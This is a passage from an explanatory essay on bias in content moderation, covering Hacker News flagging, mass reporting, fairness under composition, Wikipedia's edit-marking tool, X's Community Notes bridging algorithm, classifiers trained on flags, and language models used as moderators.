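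They did this partly by learning how the code worked. MIT Civic Media Class' *Manipulating Algorithms for Advantage in a Public Sphere* quotes Peterson's explanation that the group voted left-leaning stories down soon after they appeared. Digg's software then kept those stories off the front page, even if other users voted for them later. The group had also worked out that comments helped a story rise, so members avoided commenting on liberal stories and posted outrageous comments on conservative ones to provoke liberals into replying.

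On Hacker News, the second tactic would have to work in reverse. A group could sink a story there by starting a long argument under it, because the site demotes stories with overheated discussions. The same political motive would then lead to opposite behaviour on the two sites because their code rewards different things, even though neither site's rule mentions politics.

On larger platforms, people call this kind of campaign mass reporting. Meisner (2023), in *The weaponization of platform governance*, defines it as targeted, automated flagging meant to get a creator's posts removed or account banned, and treats it as harassment. One person Zhang et al. interviewed described friends and colleagues whose accounts were suspended after hostile users all reported them for spam or some other invented offence.

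It is hard to tell how common malicious flagging is, because most of the evidence comes from people who believe they were targets. Are (2024), in *Flagging as a silencing tool*, surveyed Instagram and TikTok users about it and found that neither side could see how flags affect moderation. People who flag rarely learn the result, and people who lose their accounts cannot be sure why. Creators in Ethiopia have blamed mass reporting for sudden suspensions, often at times of rivalry with other creators. TikTok replied that there was no concrete evidence beyond a few anecdotes, and that it reviews a video's content when users report it (BHRRC, *Ethiopia media report alleges that the weaponization of content moderation is silencing*). Such reviews should protect innocent videos if they are accurate, but only TikTok has the records needed to check whether they do.

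### What the Hacker News moderators found

Hacker News's moderators can see who flagged each story, but Garrett could not. In December 2025, dang said political stories were flagged by a coalition of users who want hardly any politics on the site and users who flag only stories that favour the opposing side. He added that the flaggers almost always had established accounts, so he was not very worried about fake accounts or paid influencers. That doesn't rule out coordination, since real people with old accounts can agree on what to flag.

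A few weeks later, dang checked every account that had flagged one disputed story. About half a dozen seemed to flag only for political reasons, which he called a small fraction of the total. To show that the others had broader motives, he listed 56 other stories they had flagged. The list includes "Introduction to PostgreSQL Indexes", "Dark Mode Sucks", an article about smiling sheep in the Lake District, and reports of the killing of the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk and of a massacre in Iran.

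This is better evidence than anything in the 2014 thread, because it comes from the records of individual flaggers. It makes it unlikely that a purely political group supplied most of the flags on that story. But dang was looking for accounts that flagged nothing except politics, and someone who also flags dull programming tutorials can still flag political stories from only one side, so half a dozen is closer to a minimum than a full count of biased flaggers. A stricter check would look only at each account's political flags and see whether they favoured one side. dang also chose the examples himself, and outsiders could not repeat the check, so they have to trust him, as a user called ryandrake noted in reply.

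A few partisans can also matter more than their numbers suggest. Suppose a story dies at 35 flags, and 30 users flag every political story because they want no politics on the site. If six partisans flag the stories of one side and two flag the stories of the other, the first side's stories get 36 flags and die, while the other side's get 32 and survive. The six supply only a sixth of the flags on the stories they help to kill, but without them those stories would survive too. (The numbers are invented. dang didn't say how many people had flagged the story or how many flags it takes to kill one.)

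In the December comment, dang treated the flaggers' motives as secondary and judged flagging mainly by whether it kept most political stories off the front page. By that measure, he thought it was working reasonably well. But this measure can't detect the partisan bias that many of the complaints were about. If users submit 20 political stories from each side and flags remove all but four, flagging has kept most political stories off the front page, even if all four come from the same side.

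## How fair parts can make a biased system, and biased parts a fairer one

A site's code and its users can each seem unbiased when checked separately, yet produce a biased result together. Suppose every reader flags one post in 500, whatever its subject, and the software removes any post that collects five flags. If the site shows each post about programming to 1,000 readers and each post about discrimination to 2,000, it will remove about 5 per cent of the programming posts and about 37 per cent of the discrimination posts.

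### How a larger audience can sink a subject

A post gets two flags on average from 1,000 readers and four from 2,000. The actual number varies by chance, so a post that averages two flags will still reach the removal limit of five about 5 per cent of the time. Doubling the audience makes removal about seven times as likely, because a post that averages four flags is already close to the limit.

If the posts on both subjects are equally good, this system is biased by the standard that equally good posts should be equally likely to stay up. The flag-rate formula would not reveal the cause, because it ignores how many people saw each post. Bad posts can do more harm when they are popular, which could justify sending popular posts to a moderator sooner, but four flags from 2,000 readers are no better evidence against a post than two from 1,000.

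Requiring the same number of flags per reader, which means ten flags for a post with 2,000 readers, would overcorrect. The site would then remove only 0.8 per cent of the discrimination posts, because chance has less effect on the share of readers who flag a post when the audience is larger. A limit of eight flags would remove about 5 per cent, but only while readers flag one post in 500. If they flagged twice as often, a limit of five would remove 37 per cent of the programming posts, and a limit of eight would remove 55 per cent of the discrimination posts.

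A bias among the readers could also make the removal rates equal. If they flagged posts about discrimination only half as readily, those posts would average two flags and about 5 per cent of them would be removed, the same as for the programming posts. An auditor who examined only the readers would correctly report that they favoured posts about discrimination, even though the removal rates were equal.

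On Hacker News, flags lower a story's rank before they kill it, so a flagged story loses some of the readers who might have flagged it next. This should reduce the effect of a large audience, though probably not eliminate it.

### Two fair advertisers

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that many kinds of systems can be unfair even when each of their components is fair. They mostly define fairness as individual fairness, which requires that any two people's chances of a good outcome differ no more than the people themselves differ in ways that matter for the task. Two people who are equally qualified for a job, for example, must have the same chance of seeing an advertisement for it.

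In their main example, a web page has room for one advertisement, and an employer competes for the space with a seller of household goods. Suppose Ann and Beth are equally qualified for the job, but Ann is much more likely to want household goods. The employer bids to reach each of them half the time, which is fair. The seller bids 60 per cent of the time for Ann and 20 per cent for Beth, which is also fair if their interest in household goods differs by that much. The seller pays more and wins whenever both bid, so:

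chance of seeing the job advertisement = (1 − chance that the seller bids) × chance that the employer bids

Ann's chance of seeing the job advertisement is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent, and Beth's is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. If the seller had bid equally often for both, their chances would have been equal. The percentages are invented, but the formula comes from a proof by Dwork and Ilvento. They showed that for any two tasks on which people differ, and any rule for choosing between competing bids, some pair of fair advertisers will produce an unfair result, though other pairs won't.

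Dwork and Ilvento also suggest fixing this by picking one advertiser at random and letting only that one decide whether to bid. If a fair coin picks the advertiser, Ann and Beth would each see the job advertisement 25 per cent of the time. The drawback is that more advertising space would stay empty, since Ann would see no advertisement 45 per cent of the time instead of 20.

A cruder repair can hide the problem. Suppose the employer notices that it is reaching too few women and raises its bids for all of them. If the seller values new mothers most and still outbids the employer for them, the extra job advertisements will go to other women. The total number of women reached will look right, but new mothers will still miss out. The employer may not be allowed to record who is a mother, in which case it cannot detect this from its own data.

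Their college admissions example is closer to flagging because it combines many decisions about one person. If every college has a 20 per cent chance of admitting a certain kind of student, one who applies to two colleges has a 36 per cent chance of getting in somewhere, and one who applies to five has a 67 per cent chance, even though each college treats them alike. A post with a larger audience also faces more decisions, but each one is another chance of being removed.

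### Where to draw the boundary

Checking the parts separately can mislead, so an investigator has to decide what the whole system includes. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) warns against treating a machine-learning model alone as the whole system, a mistake it calls the framing trap. Its example is software that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will fail to appear for a hearing. The developers might guarantee that racial disparities in the scores stay below some limit. But a judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention, and judges don't follow the scores consistently.

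Suppose the software rates 30 of every 100 defendants as high risk in each of two groups. If the judge detains all 30 in the first group but overrides the score for ten in the second, the detention rates are 30 and 20 per cent. The scores show no disparity between the groups, but defendants care about whether they are detained.

Selbst and colleagues describe three frames. The algorithmic frame covers how well a model turns its inputs into outputs. The data frame also covers where the inputs and outputs come from, and the sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions around the model. When dang said that none of the code considered social issues, he was using only the algorithmic frame, and by calling flags "inputs" he left out the people who flag.

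Selbst and colleagues go further and argue that fairness belongs to social and legal systems, so calling a tool fair or unfair apart from its social context is a category error. Their argument fits the five-flag rule, which we can't judge until we know who reads and flags what. It fits Hacker News's old penalty on "NSA" less well, since the effect of that rule didn't depend on the users.

Widening the boundary also has no natural stopping point. An analysis that includes the judge might have to include the police who made the arrests, and then the legislators who wrote the laws. A workable compromise is to include everything between the rule and the outcome that people complain about. For Hacker News, that means the readers, the flaggers and the moderators.

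### A biased model on Wikipedia

Dwork and Ilvento also noted that seemingly unfair components can make a fair system if they are combined carefully. Wikipedia provides some evidence of this in practice. Volunteers there check recent edits and undo the ones they consider damaging. They can see whether an editor has an account, and they know that people without one cause more trouble on average. They may therefore be too suspicious of good edits by unregistered editors and miss bad edits by registered ones.

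TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied a tool that marks suspicious edits for volunteers, who decide what to revert. (The paper calls the marks flags, but software adds them, not users.) A machine-learning model estimates the probability that each edit is damaging. If the probability passes a threshold, the tool adds a coloured mark showing that the edit is "maybe", "likely" or "very likely" damaging. The researchers compared the model's predictions with human judgements and found that the model was biased against unregistered editors.

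The thresholds were arbitrary, so an edit that scored just above one was about as likely to be damaging as an edit that scored just below it. Only the first was marked, so if volunteers reverted many more edits just above the threshold, the mark was probably the reason. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. The table gives their average estimates, which they plotted for the English edition.

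| Mark | Editors | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

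The gap between unregistered and registered editors fell from 8.9 to 4.9 percentage points at the lowest threshold and from 18 to 5.7 points at the middle one. So a model biased against unregistered editors led volunteers to treat the two groups more equally, probably because the marks drew their attention to bad edits by registered editors that they would otherwise have let pass.

The gap shrank because volunteers reverted more marked edits from both groups, with a larger increase for registered editors, and not because they became more lenient towards unregistered ones. Better evidence that unregistered editors benefited comes from reverts that a third person later undid, which the researchers treat as a sign that the revert was unfair. Among reverts of unregistered editors' work, the share later undone fell from 3.08 to 2.81 per cent at the middle threshold and from 3.33 to 2.92 per cent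 at the highest. These changes are small, and they might not reflect fewer mistakes, because a mark might also discourage people from defending a good edit.

Other results went the opposite way. At the highest threshold, the mark increased the odds of a revert slightly more for unregistered editors than for registered ones, although TeBlunthuis and colleagues trust this result less because bots on some editions revert such edits automatically. A more troubling result, in the last two rows of the table, concerns user pages, Wikipedia's version of profiles, which newcomers often lack. The lowest mark widened the gap between registered editors without a user page and those with one from 1.6 to 10.7 points, while the two higher marks had no detectable effect on it.

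One explanation the researchers consider is that volunteers had not been unduly suspicious of editors without user pages. If so, the marks would have had less human bias to counteract, and the model had some bias against these editors too. Whether a biased model helps would then depend on how people judge edits without it.

The method measures what happens near the thresholds, so it provides little evidence about edits that are obviously good or obviously terrible. It also can't show whether Wikipedia as a whole became fairer after the tool was introduced. The researchers tried comparing the periods before and after, but revert rates varied too much over time.

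### How Community Notes combines partisan raters

The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses people's biases more deliberately. In its Community Notes programme, enrolled users write short notes to correct misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Researchers call this method bridging (Andreou and Sirivianos, *Two Fault Lines*, 2026).

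The software first turns the ratings into numbers: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then places every rater and every note on a line, so that people who rate the same notes in the same way end up close together. Nobody tells it who is on the left or the right. It chooses these positions, along with the other quantities in the formula below, to predict the actual ratings as well as possible:

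predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of the line and negative when they are on opposite sides. It therefore accounts for the support a note gets from its own side, and the note's helpfulness is what remains. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), X's basic rule is to show a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its position is between −0.5 and 0.5. The live system adds more models and filters.

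For example, suppose the baseline is 0.2 and 100 raters of average leniency sit at either +1 or −1. Both sides give the first note an average rating of 0.7. Its position is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.5, so X shows it. The second note gets an average of 0.85 from 80 raters at +1 and 0.1 from 20 raters at −1. Its overall average is also 0.7, but the formula gives it a position of 0.375 and a helpfulness of only 0.275, so it stays hidden. (The real software also pulls its estimates towards zero when a note has few ratings.)

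A site that averaged the ratings would treat the two notes alike, and the side with more raters could decide what everyone saw. Under the bridging rule, the result can favour neither party even if every rater is partisan, as long as both sides take part.

In the United States, the positions match party politics closely. In *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) reconstructed the positions from X's public data. They found that 95 per cent of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress were on one side of the line, and 94.6 per cent of those on posts by Democratic members were on the other.

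The rule may also have changed the people it relies on. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that contributors and notes were less ideologically divided after X introduced bridging in March 2022 than before. Other things changed on the site over those years, so the rule may not explain the whole decrease.

### Can rater bias explain the partisan gap?

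Renault and colleagues used Community Notes to test whether Republicans share more misleading posts or face biased judges. They examined 218,382 English-language notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. Of the 19,569 that won enough agreement, 13,658 were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times the 5,911 on posts by Democrats. Democrats were the larger group in a random sample of posts, so the difference is not explained by Republicans posting more.

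The researchers argue against rater bias by comparing the notes that contributors proposed with those that succeeded. Of the proposed notes, 60 per cent were on Republican posts, which could have happened because Democrats outnumbered Republicans among the contributors. But the bridging rule discounts one-sided support, so in that case the share on Republican posts should have been smaller among the successful notes. Instead it rose to 70 per cent, because about 10.4 per cent of the notes on Republican posts succeeded, compared with 6.8 per cent of those on Democratic posts.

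This is good evidence that the gap doesn't come from an excess of Democratic raters. It is weaker evidence that the gap doesn't come from the two sides rating differently. If Republican raters were more willing than Democratic ones to accept a correction of their own side, notes on Republican posts would reach agreement more easily, even if both parties' posts were equally misleading. The formula partly allows for this by estimating each rater's position, but it bases that estimate only on the ratings. Renault and colleagues don't show that such a difference exists, so it is only a possibility that their argument doesn't rule out.

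Among posts still on X in March 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 8.3 per cent of the American left-leaning posts with proposed notes had a successful one, compared with 12.9 per cent of the right-leaning posts. They warned that left-leaning users may be more likely to delete a post after a note appears on it, which would exaggerate the difference.

### The subjects that stay uncorrected

Even if bridging treats the parties evenly, it lets through a much larger share of notes on some subjects than on others. In the United States, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 39 per cent of notes about scams and impersonation succeeded, but only 6 per cent of those about presidential candidates and parties and 5.5 per cent of those about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Andreou and Sirivianos found the same pattern in worldwide data from June 2026, with X publishing 27.2 per cent of notes about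 scams, 7.4 per cent of those about elections and 6.7 per cent of those about immigration.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti blame the design, a conclusion they put in the title of a revised version, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2026). The rule withholds notes that divide raters, and even an accurate note can divide them if its subject is divisive.

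The publication rates alone don't prove it, because contributors may write worse notes about politics. The notes themselves clearly affect the rates. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that X displayed 18 per cent of the notes that AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026, but only 8.9 per cent of those that people wrote, although both kinds went through the same rating process. The AI accounts may have written better notes or chosen easier subjects.

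It is harder to blame bad notes for what happened during the 2026 mayoral election in Los Angeles. A false rumour spread on X that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes, and users proposed fifty notes to correct it. X showed none of them because raters could not agree on facts that anyone could check, as DiResta explains in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*.

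The software worked as intended there if the standard is agreement between opposing sides. Judged by accuracy, however, the rule is biased in favour of divisive falsehoods, which are more likely to escape correction than a fake investment scheme. Bridging therefore reduces bias between parties but probably increases bias between subjects. Hacker News has a similar problem with divisive subjects, but there the quarrel pushes down the story itself, while on X it blocks the correction.

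Besides political division, Andreou and Sirivianos found a second line along which raters differ, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and established news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided the left from the right, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little division along the second line, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and adding the second line to the formula would not get them published under the present rule. But it would let X see that people who distrust institutions, or people who trust them, had found those notes helpful.

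Missing ratings cause errors even when every rater is honest. When Truong and colleagues ran X's software on simulated honest raters who each rated every note, it withheld only about 1 per cent of the helpful notes. When each note got a more realistic number of ratings, it withheld more than 40 per cent in every version they tried. They also found that a small minority of malicious raters could suppress helpful notes. Real raters are also an uneven sample. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that the most active raters are also the most polarised.

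Small language communities suffer from the same shortage of ratings. X had published 7.8 per cent of notes in Greek, compared with 10.9 per cent of all notes. But Greek notes typically had 19 ratings, while notes in general had 37, and when Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for this, the Greek figure rose to 11.7 per cent. The rule treats Greek like any other language, but it requires ratings from both sides, and a small community supplies fewer of them. This is the reverse of the example of the five flags, where a subject lost out because too many people saw it.

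Meta has adopted similar notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its *Community Notes* page states that "Meta does not decide what gets rated or written", a defence much like dang's. That may be true of the notes and the ratings, but it leaves out the rule that combines them. As Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out, a platform decides how much divisive content goes uncorrected when it sets the threshold for agreement.

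### Can a system be biased when nobody in it is?

In the example of the five flags, no reader disliked either subject, and no programmer wrote a rule about either. In debates about institutional racism, philosophers have similarly argued over whether an institution can be racist if none of the people who built it or work in it are.

Jorge Garcia argued in *The Heart of Racism* (1996) that racism consists of ill will or disregard towards people because of their race. In his view, it begins in individuals, and an institution becomes racist when such attitudes affect how people design or run it. A harmful effect on one race is not enough to make it racist. But officials can make an institution racist without hating anyone, if they know that a rule hurts a racial group and keep it because they care too little about that group.

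Sally Haslanger replied in *Oppressions: Racial and Other* (2004) that this leaves out wrongs that lie in social arrangements. A person can oppress others by abusing power, but an institution can also oppress people without any individual oppressor. On her account, this happens when belonging to a group is linked, and not by accident, to an unjust disadvantage that the institution creates, perpetuates or reinforces.

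If the Toronto school boards chose alphabetical order only because it was convenient, Garcia would not call the delay for Chinese-Canadian children racist. Haslanger's account depends on whether the delay was unjust and whether its link with ancestry was more than a coincidence, not on the boards' motives. Surnames follow ancestry, so the link was not a coincidence, but a single delay of two weeks may be too minor to count as oppression unless it belongs to a larger pattern.

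Garcia's account keeps racism a serious moral charge and explains what is wrong with the people who deserve that charge. Its weakness appears when two boards adopt the same rule with the same effects, one out of contempt for a group and the other without thinking about it. On Garcia's view only the first rule is racist, although the children affected by either rule have the same reason to want it changed. Garcia can answer that the second rule may be unjust without being racist.

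Haslanger can criticise both rules in the same terms, but her account needs a separate theory of which disadvantages are unjust, which we can't get from figures on who waited longest.

On the narrower question of bias, Haslanger's side has the better case. Neither Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition nor Kelly's requires a biased person. The example of the five flags shows why that is sensible. The readers already treat both subjects alike, so fairer readers wouldn't change the result, but a different threshold would.

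Attitudes can still matter once people know what a system does. Suppose the site's owners learned why posts about discrimination kept disappearing, but left the limit at five flags because they didn't care about the people writing those posts. If that disregard was racial, Garcia too would condemn the system, even though the code, the readers and the removal rates had not changed.

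## When flags become training data

A flag on Hacker News affects the story that a user flagged. A site can also use its old flags to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The classifier can then rank a new post lower even if nobody has flagged it.

### How a program learns from flags

Training starts with a collection of old posts and a label for each one, in this case "flagged" or "not flagged". The program turns each post into numbers, for instance by noting which words it contains, and gives every word a weight. It then adjusts the weights until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. These weights are the model's parameters. One common method, logistic regression, combines them like this:

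probability of a flag = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is 1 if the post contains a certain word and 0 if it doesn't, each w is that word's weight, and b sets the probability for a post with none of the words.

Suppose a site has 10,000 old posts, and 1,000 of them contain the word "harassment". Users flagged 200 of those 1,000 (20 per cent) and 450 of the other 9,000 (5 per cent). If the program looks only at this word, it will set b to about −2.94 and the word's weight to about 1.56. As soon as someone submits a new post with the word, the program gives it a 20 per cent probability of being flagged.

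If the site lowers every post whose probability of being flagged is above 15 per cent, it will lower all new posts that mention harassment, although users had objected to only one in five. A real classifier uses thousands of words and can separate many of the posts that users would flag from the rest, but it will still treat posts it can't distinguish the same way.

The program also can't determine why a post wasn't flagged. Readers may have approved of it, or hardly anyone may have seen it, and the label is "not flagged" in both cases.

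Suppose everyone who had flagged posts about harassment left the site. If the site relied on live flags, such posts would recover at once, but a classifier trained on those users' flags would keep lowering those posts until somebody retrained it. In this respect, the learned weight is like Hacker News's old penalty on "NSA".

### Does the bias now belong to the algorithm?

If "algorithm" is used in the middle sense, which includes learned data, then the algorithm is biased. The weight of 1.56 is part of the running program, and it puts posts about harassment at a disadvantage.

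A defender of the narrow sense can correctly point out that the training procedure would have given "harassment" a negative weight if users had flagged posts containing it less often than other posts. But training produces a second set of rules, the weights, which a clerk with a calculator could apply to a new post without using any judgement. The trained classifier is therefore an algorithm in the narrow sense too. One of its rules singles out posts with a particular word, as did the "NSA" rule, which even dang counted as an exception.

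The defender could answer that the weights are only data and the algorithm is the formula that uses them. But this is like moving a list of penalised words into a separate file and then claiming that no subject appears in the rule. The answer also makes dang's phrase "the inputs users give it" much less accurate, because the classifier's only input is the text of the new post.

A better defence is that the weight is accurate. If posts about harassment really break the rules four times as often as other posts, a classifier that reflects this difference isn't departing from the site's guidelines, though it may still be unfair to people whose posts about harassment follow the rules.

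### LeCun and Gebru

In June 2020, AI researchers argued over a similar question about a program that had learned from photographs. PULSE, a model from Duke University, turns a blurry picture of a face into a realistic, sharp one. Someone gave it a pixelated but recognisable picture of Barack Obama, and it produced a picture of a white man. VentureBeat reported that it also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair.

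Yann LeCun responded on Twitter that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." He wrote that PULSE made everyone look white because its training photographs mainly showed white people, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She referred him to a tutorial in which she had argued that fairness is about society as well as data and mathematics.

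LeCun protested that he had never called data the "only" source of bias. In a thread that The Gradient reproduced, he listed five sources of societal bias: the data, the features a program looks at, the model's architecture, its objective, and how people deploy it. But he maintained that data were now the main source, because modern systems learn features from raw data, whereas programmers used to choose them by hand and introduced their own biases in doing so.

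LeCun's example of Senegal changes the photographs but keeps the same program, so it shows that the photographs affected the result, but not that the program had no effect. In fact, LeCun's preferred remedy was to show the program each category of face equally often during training, which corrects the result without collecting new photographs. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, pointed out that this was "also an algorithmic choice".

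El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that even if a program trained on pictures of the whole American population, the faces it produced would depend on how it measured its errors. Suppose ten sharp faces fit a blurry picture equally well, and the brightness of the skin is 80 in seven of them and 20 in three. A program that minimises its squared error will choose the mean, 62, while one that minimises its absolute error will choose the median, 80. El Mhamdi expected squared error to make more people look white. In this example it produces the darker face, but he was right that changing the error measure can change the result even when the photographs stay the same.

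LeCun and Gebru disagreed less than their quarrel suggests. LeCun accepted that bias has several sources, and Gebru had not denied that PULSE's photographs were unbalanced. He was explaining one model's mistake, while she was objecting to a habit of treating such mistakes as the whole problem. The argument then shifted to tone. LeCun asked for a "non-emotional" discussion, many researchers thought he was lecturing an expert on her own subject, and Gebru stopped replying.

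### When the data are not the problem

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made a fuller case against LeCun's emphasis in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021). She argued that without deliberate intervention, a model can amplify the bias in its data rather than merely reflect it, and that some designs amplify it more than others.

The classifier trained on flags turned a flag rate of 20 per cent into a penalty for every post about harassment. That penalty depended on the site's threshold of 15 per cent as well as on the flags. With a threshold of 25 per cent, the same weights would have lowered none of those posts.

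Hooker also doubted that the data is easy to repair. To rebalance a training set, one must know in advance which characteristics will cause problems, and label every example for those characteristics and any possible proxies for them. A discussion site whose users write under pseudonyms would struggle to do either.

Her examples of design choices include how long to train a model and whether to use differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit how much any one record can affect the result. Both choices can reduce accuracy for groups with few examples in the data. If only 20 of 10,000 training posts are in a particular dialect, limiting each post's influence may keep the model from learning much about that dialect, while hardly affecting its accuracy on the other posts.

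Stinson gives cases where complete data still lead to unfair results. In one, the k-means algorithm put both clinics in the town and none near the village, even though the data included everyone's correct address. Researchers can produce this effect with invented data points, so it can occur even if no prejudiced person influenced the data.

Her other case is the grading of British school-leavers in 2020. UK students normally get provisional university places based on mock exams and confirm them in a final exam, the A-level. The final exams were cancelled that year because of COVID-19. Teachers' grades tend to be slightly generous, so the authorities used an algorithm to bring them into line with earlier years.

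The algorithm relied heavily on each school's past results. If nobody at a school had ever earned an A*, the top grade, nobody there could get one in 2020. If a tenth of a school's students had failed in the past, the bottom tenth failed that year, however good their work was. On average, grades rose at private schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods. Some students dropped from an A* to a C and lost places at elite universities.

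Stinson argues that the fault lay in how rigidly the model applied a school's record to individual students. She thinks it was reasonable to adjust grades using that record, and she doesn't blame the data, because they covered every school and standardised exams are arguably less biased than teachers' grades. LeCun could reply that the past results reflected unequal schooling, so the data were biased after all. But even a perfectly accurate record of a school is a poor guide to an unusually good student there, and someone decided to let the record override the student's own work.

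A classifier trained on flags could make the same mistake. If it gave too much weight to the website a story came from, it would rank a careful article lower because readers had flagged worse ones from the same site.

### Whose judgements the labels record

In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) tested whether a moderation classifier reproduces the opinions of the people who label its training data. They used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten paid workers. On average, women gave slightly lower toxicity scores than men and agreed with one another a little less than men did. The researchers trained some classifiers on men's ratings and others on women's, then tested both kinds on new comments.

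| Training labels from | Share caught of comments that women found toxic | Share caught of comments that men found toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 42% | 46% |
| Women | 43% | 47% |

Whether men or women had labelled the training data made almost no difference. Both kinds of classifier matched men's judgements better than women's, so replacing male labellers with female ones would not have closed the gap. Perhaps women's ratings were harder to predict because women agreed less with one another.

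Binns and colleagues' figures show that the classifiers missed more of the comments that women found toxic, but cleared harmless comments about equally well by men's and women's standards. Their text instead describes the result as more false positives for women, which would mean that the classifiers labelled as toxic more comments that women found harmless. The researchers chose gender because it was convenient to measure and did not claim to have learned anything general about it. A split by politics or dialect might have mattered more.

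*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), by Maarten Sap and four co-authors, reports that features of African American English were correlated with labels for offensive language in widely used sets of labelled tweets. Classifiers trained on those tweets were up to twice as likely to call tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. The researchers then ran an experiment in which they reminded some labellers of a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. Those labellers were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. The labels therefore depended partly on how the researchers put the question, so even "biased data" is partly a result of design.

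### Language models as moderators

The Wikipedia ratings came from a project that also helped produce Perspective, a widely used tool for scoring comments. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), Perspective is being phased out and platforms are turning to large language models. Many of these models take a written policy as input along with the post, so an operator can change the site's rule, which used to be code, by editing a sentence.

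Chance and Chang tested how eight such systems, along with Perspective, treated 300 posts that contained one of three slurs. The communities these slurs target have reclaimed them and use them among themselves with pride or affection. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or derogatory way. The researchers measured the systems' agreement with these judgements on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Over all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where nearly every score was below zero.

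About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the systems' instructions. One system, WildGuard, marked every reclaimed post as harmful, though its makers designed it mainly to check people's conversations with chatbots.

Editing the policy made ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, more lenient but no better at telling reclaimed language from derogatory language. When the researchers told it that reclaimed language was not a violation, its average estimate of the probability that a post broke the policy fell by 13 percentage points for reclaimed posts, but also by 6 points for derogatory ones.

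The test was hard because the human judges had to assume that each author belonged to the community, which a moderator often can't know. It also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so we can't infer from it how well the best models of late 2026 would do. Chance and Chang could not say whether the gap between slurs came from training data, labelling or something else, so their study can't settle the argument between LeCun and his critics. A year earlier, *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) had found a similar weakness in existing automated moderators, which did poorly on categories underrepresented in their training.

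A language model's bias can also change without retraining. In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025), researchers had GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash look for hate speech while playing people from various groups. When a model played a member of the group under attack, it was generally more accurate but wrongly flagged more harmless posts. When it played an outsider, it missed more hateful ones. Enock and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, who flagged abuse more readily when it targeted their own side. The models' parameters stayed the same across roles and only the instructions changed, so an auditor has to test a language model with the instructions the site uses.

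*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a warning that if many sites use the same model, it could impose one standard of acceptable speech around the world. For now, differences between models may be just as real a problem. The systems Chance and Chang tested differed so much that whether a post with reclaimed language stays up may depend on which supplier the platform uses.

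### Loops between predictions and labels

A classifier's decisions can affect the data used to train its successor. The best-known example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur. If police patrol the places it identifies, they will discover more crime there, and a model trained on those discoveries will predict crime in the same places again.

Using victims' reports instead of police discoveries seems to break this loop, because victims can report a crime wherever the patrols are, but differences in reporting rates can still skew the predictions. In *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems* (2021), Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova simulated crime in Bogotá, based on a survey that had asked residents about crimes they had suffered and whether they had reported them. Because reporting rates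 differed between districts, the software's predicted hot spots moved away from some districts with a lot of crime and little reporting, towards districts where victims reported more.

If one district has 100 crimes and victims report 20 per cent of them, the software counts 20. If another has 60 crimes and victims report 50 per cent, the software counts 30 and ranks the second district as more dangerous. This error doesn't require a feedback loop, and sites that rely on flags could make it too. Retraining on more reports of the same kind won't correct it. The researchers could detect the problem only because the survey measured crime separately from reports to the police.

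A feedback loop on a website can strengthen or weaken a bias, depending on what the site records. Suppose users submit another 1,000 posts about harassment, and the classifier lowers them all, as it did before. If the site records each lowered post as a violation, it will have recorded 1,200 violations in 2,000 posts. After retraining, the predicted probability that such a post is a violation will rise from 20 to 60 per cent, even if nobody has flagged any of the new ones.

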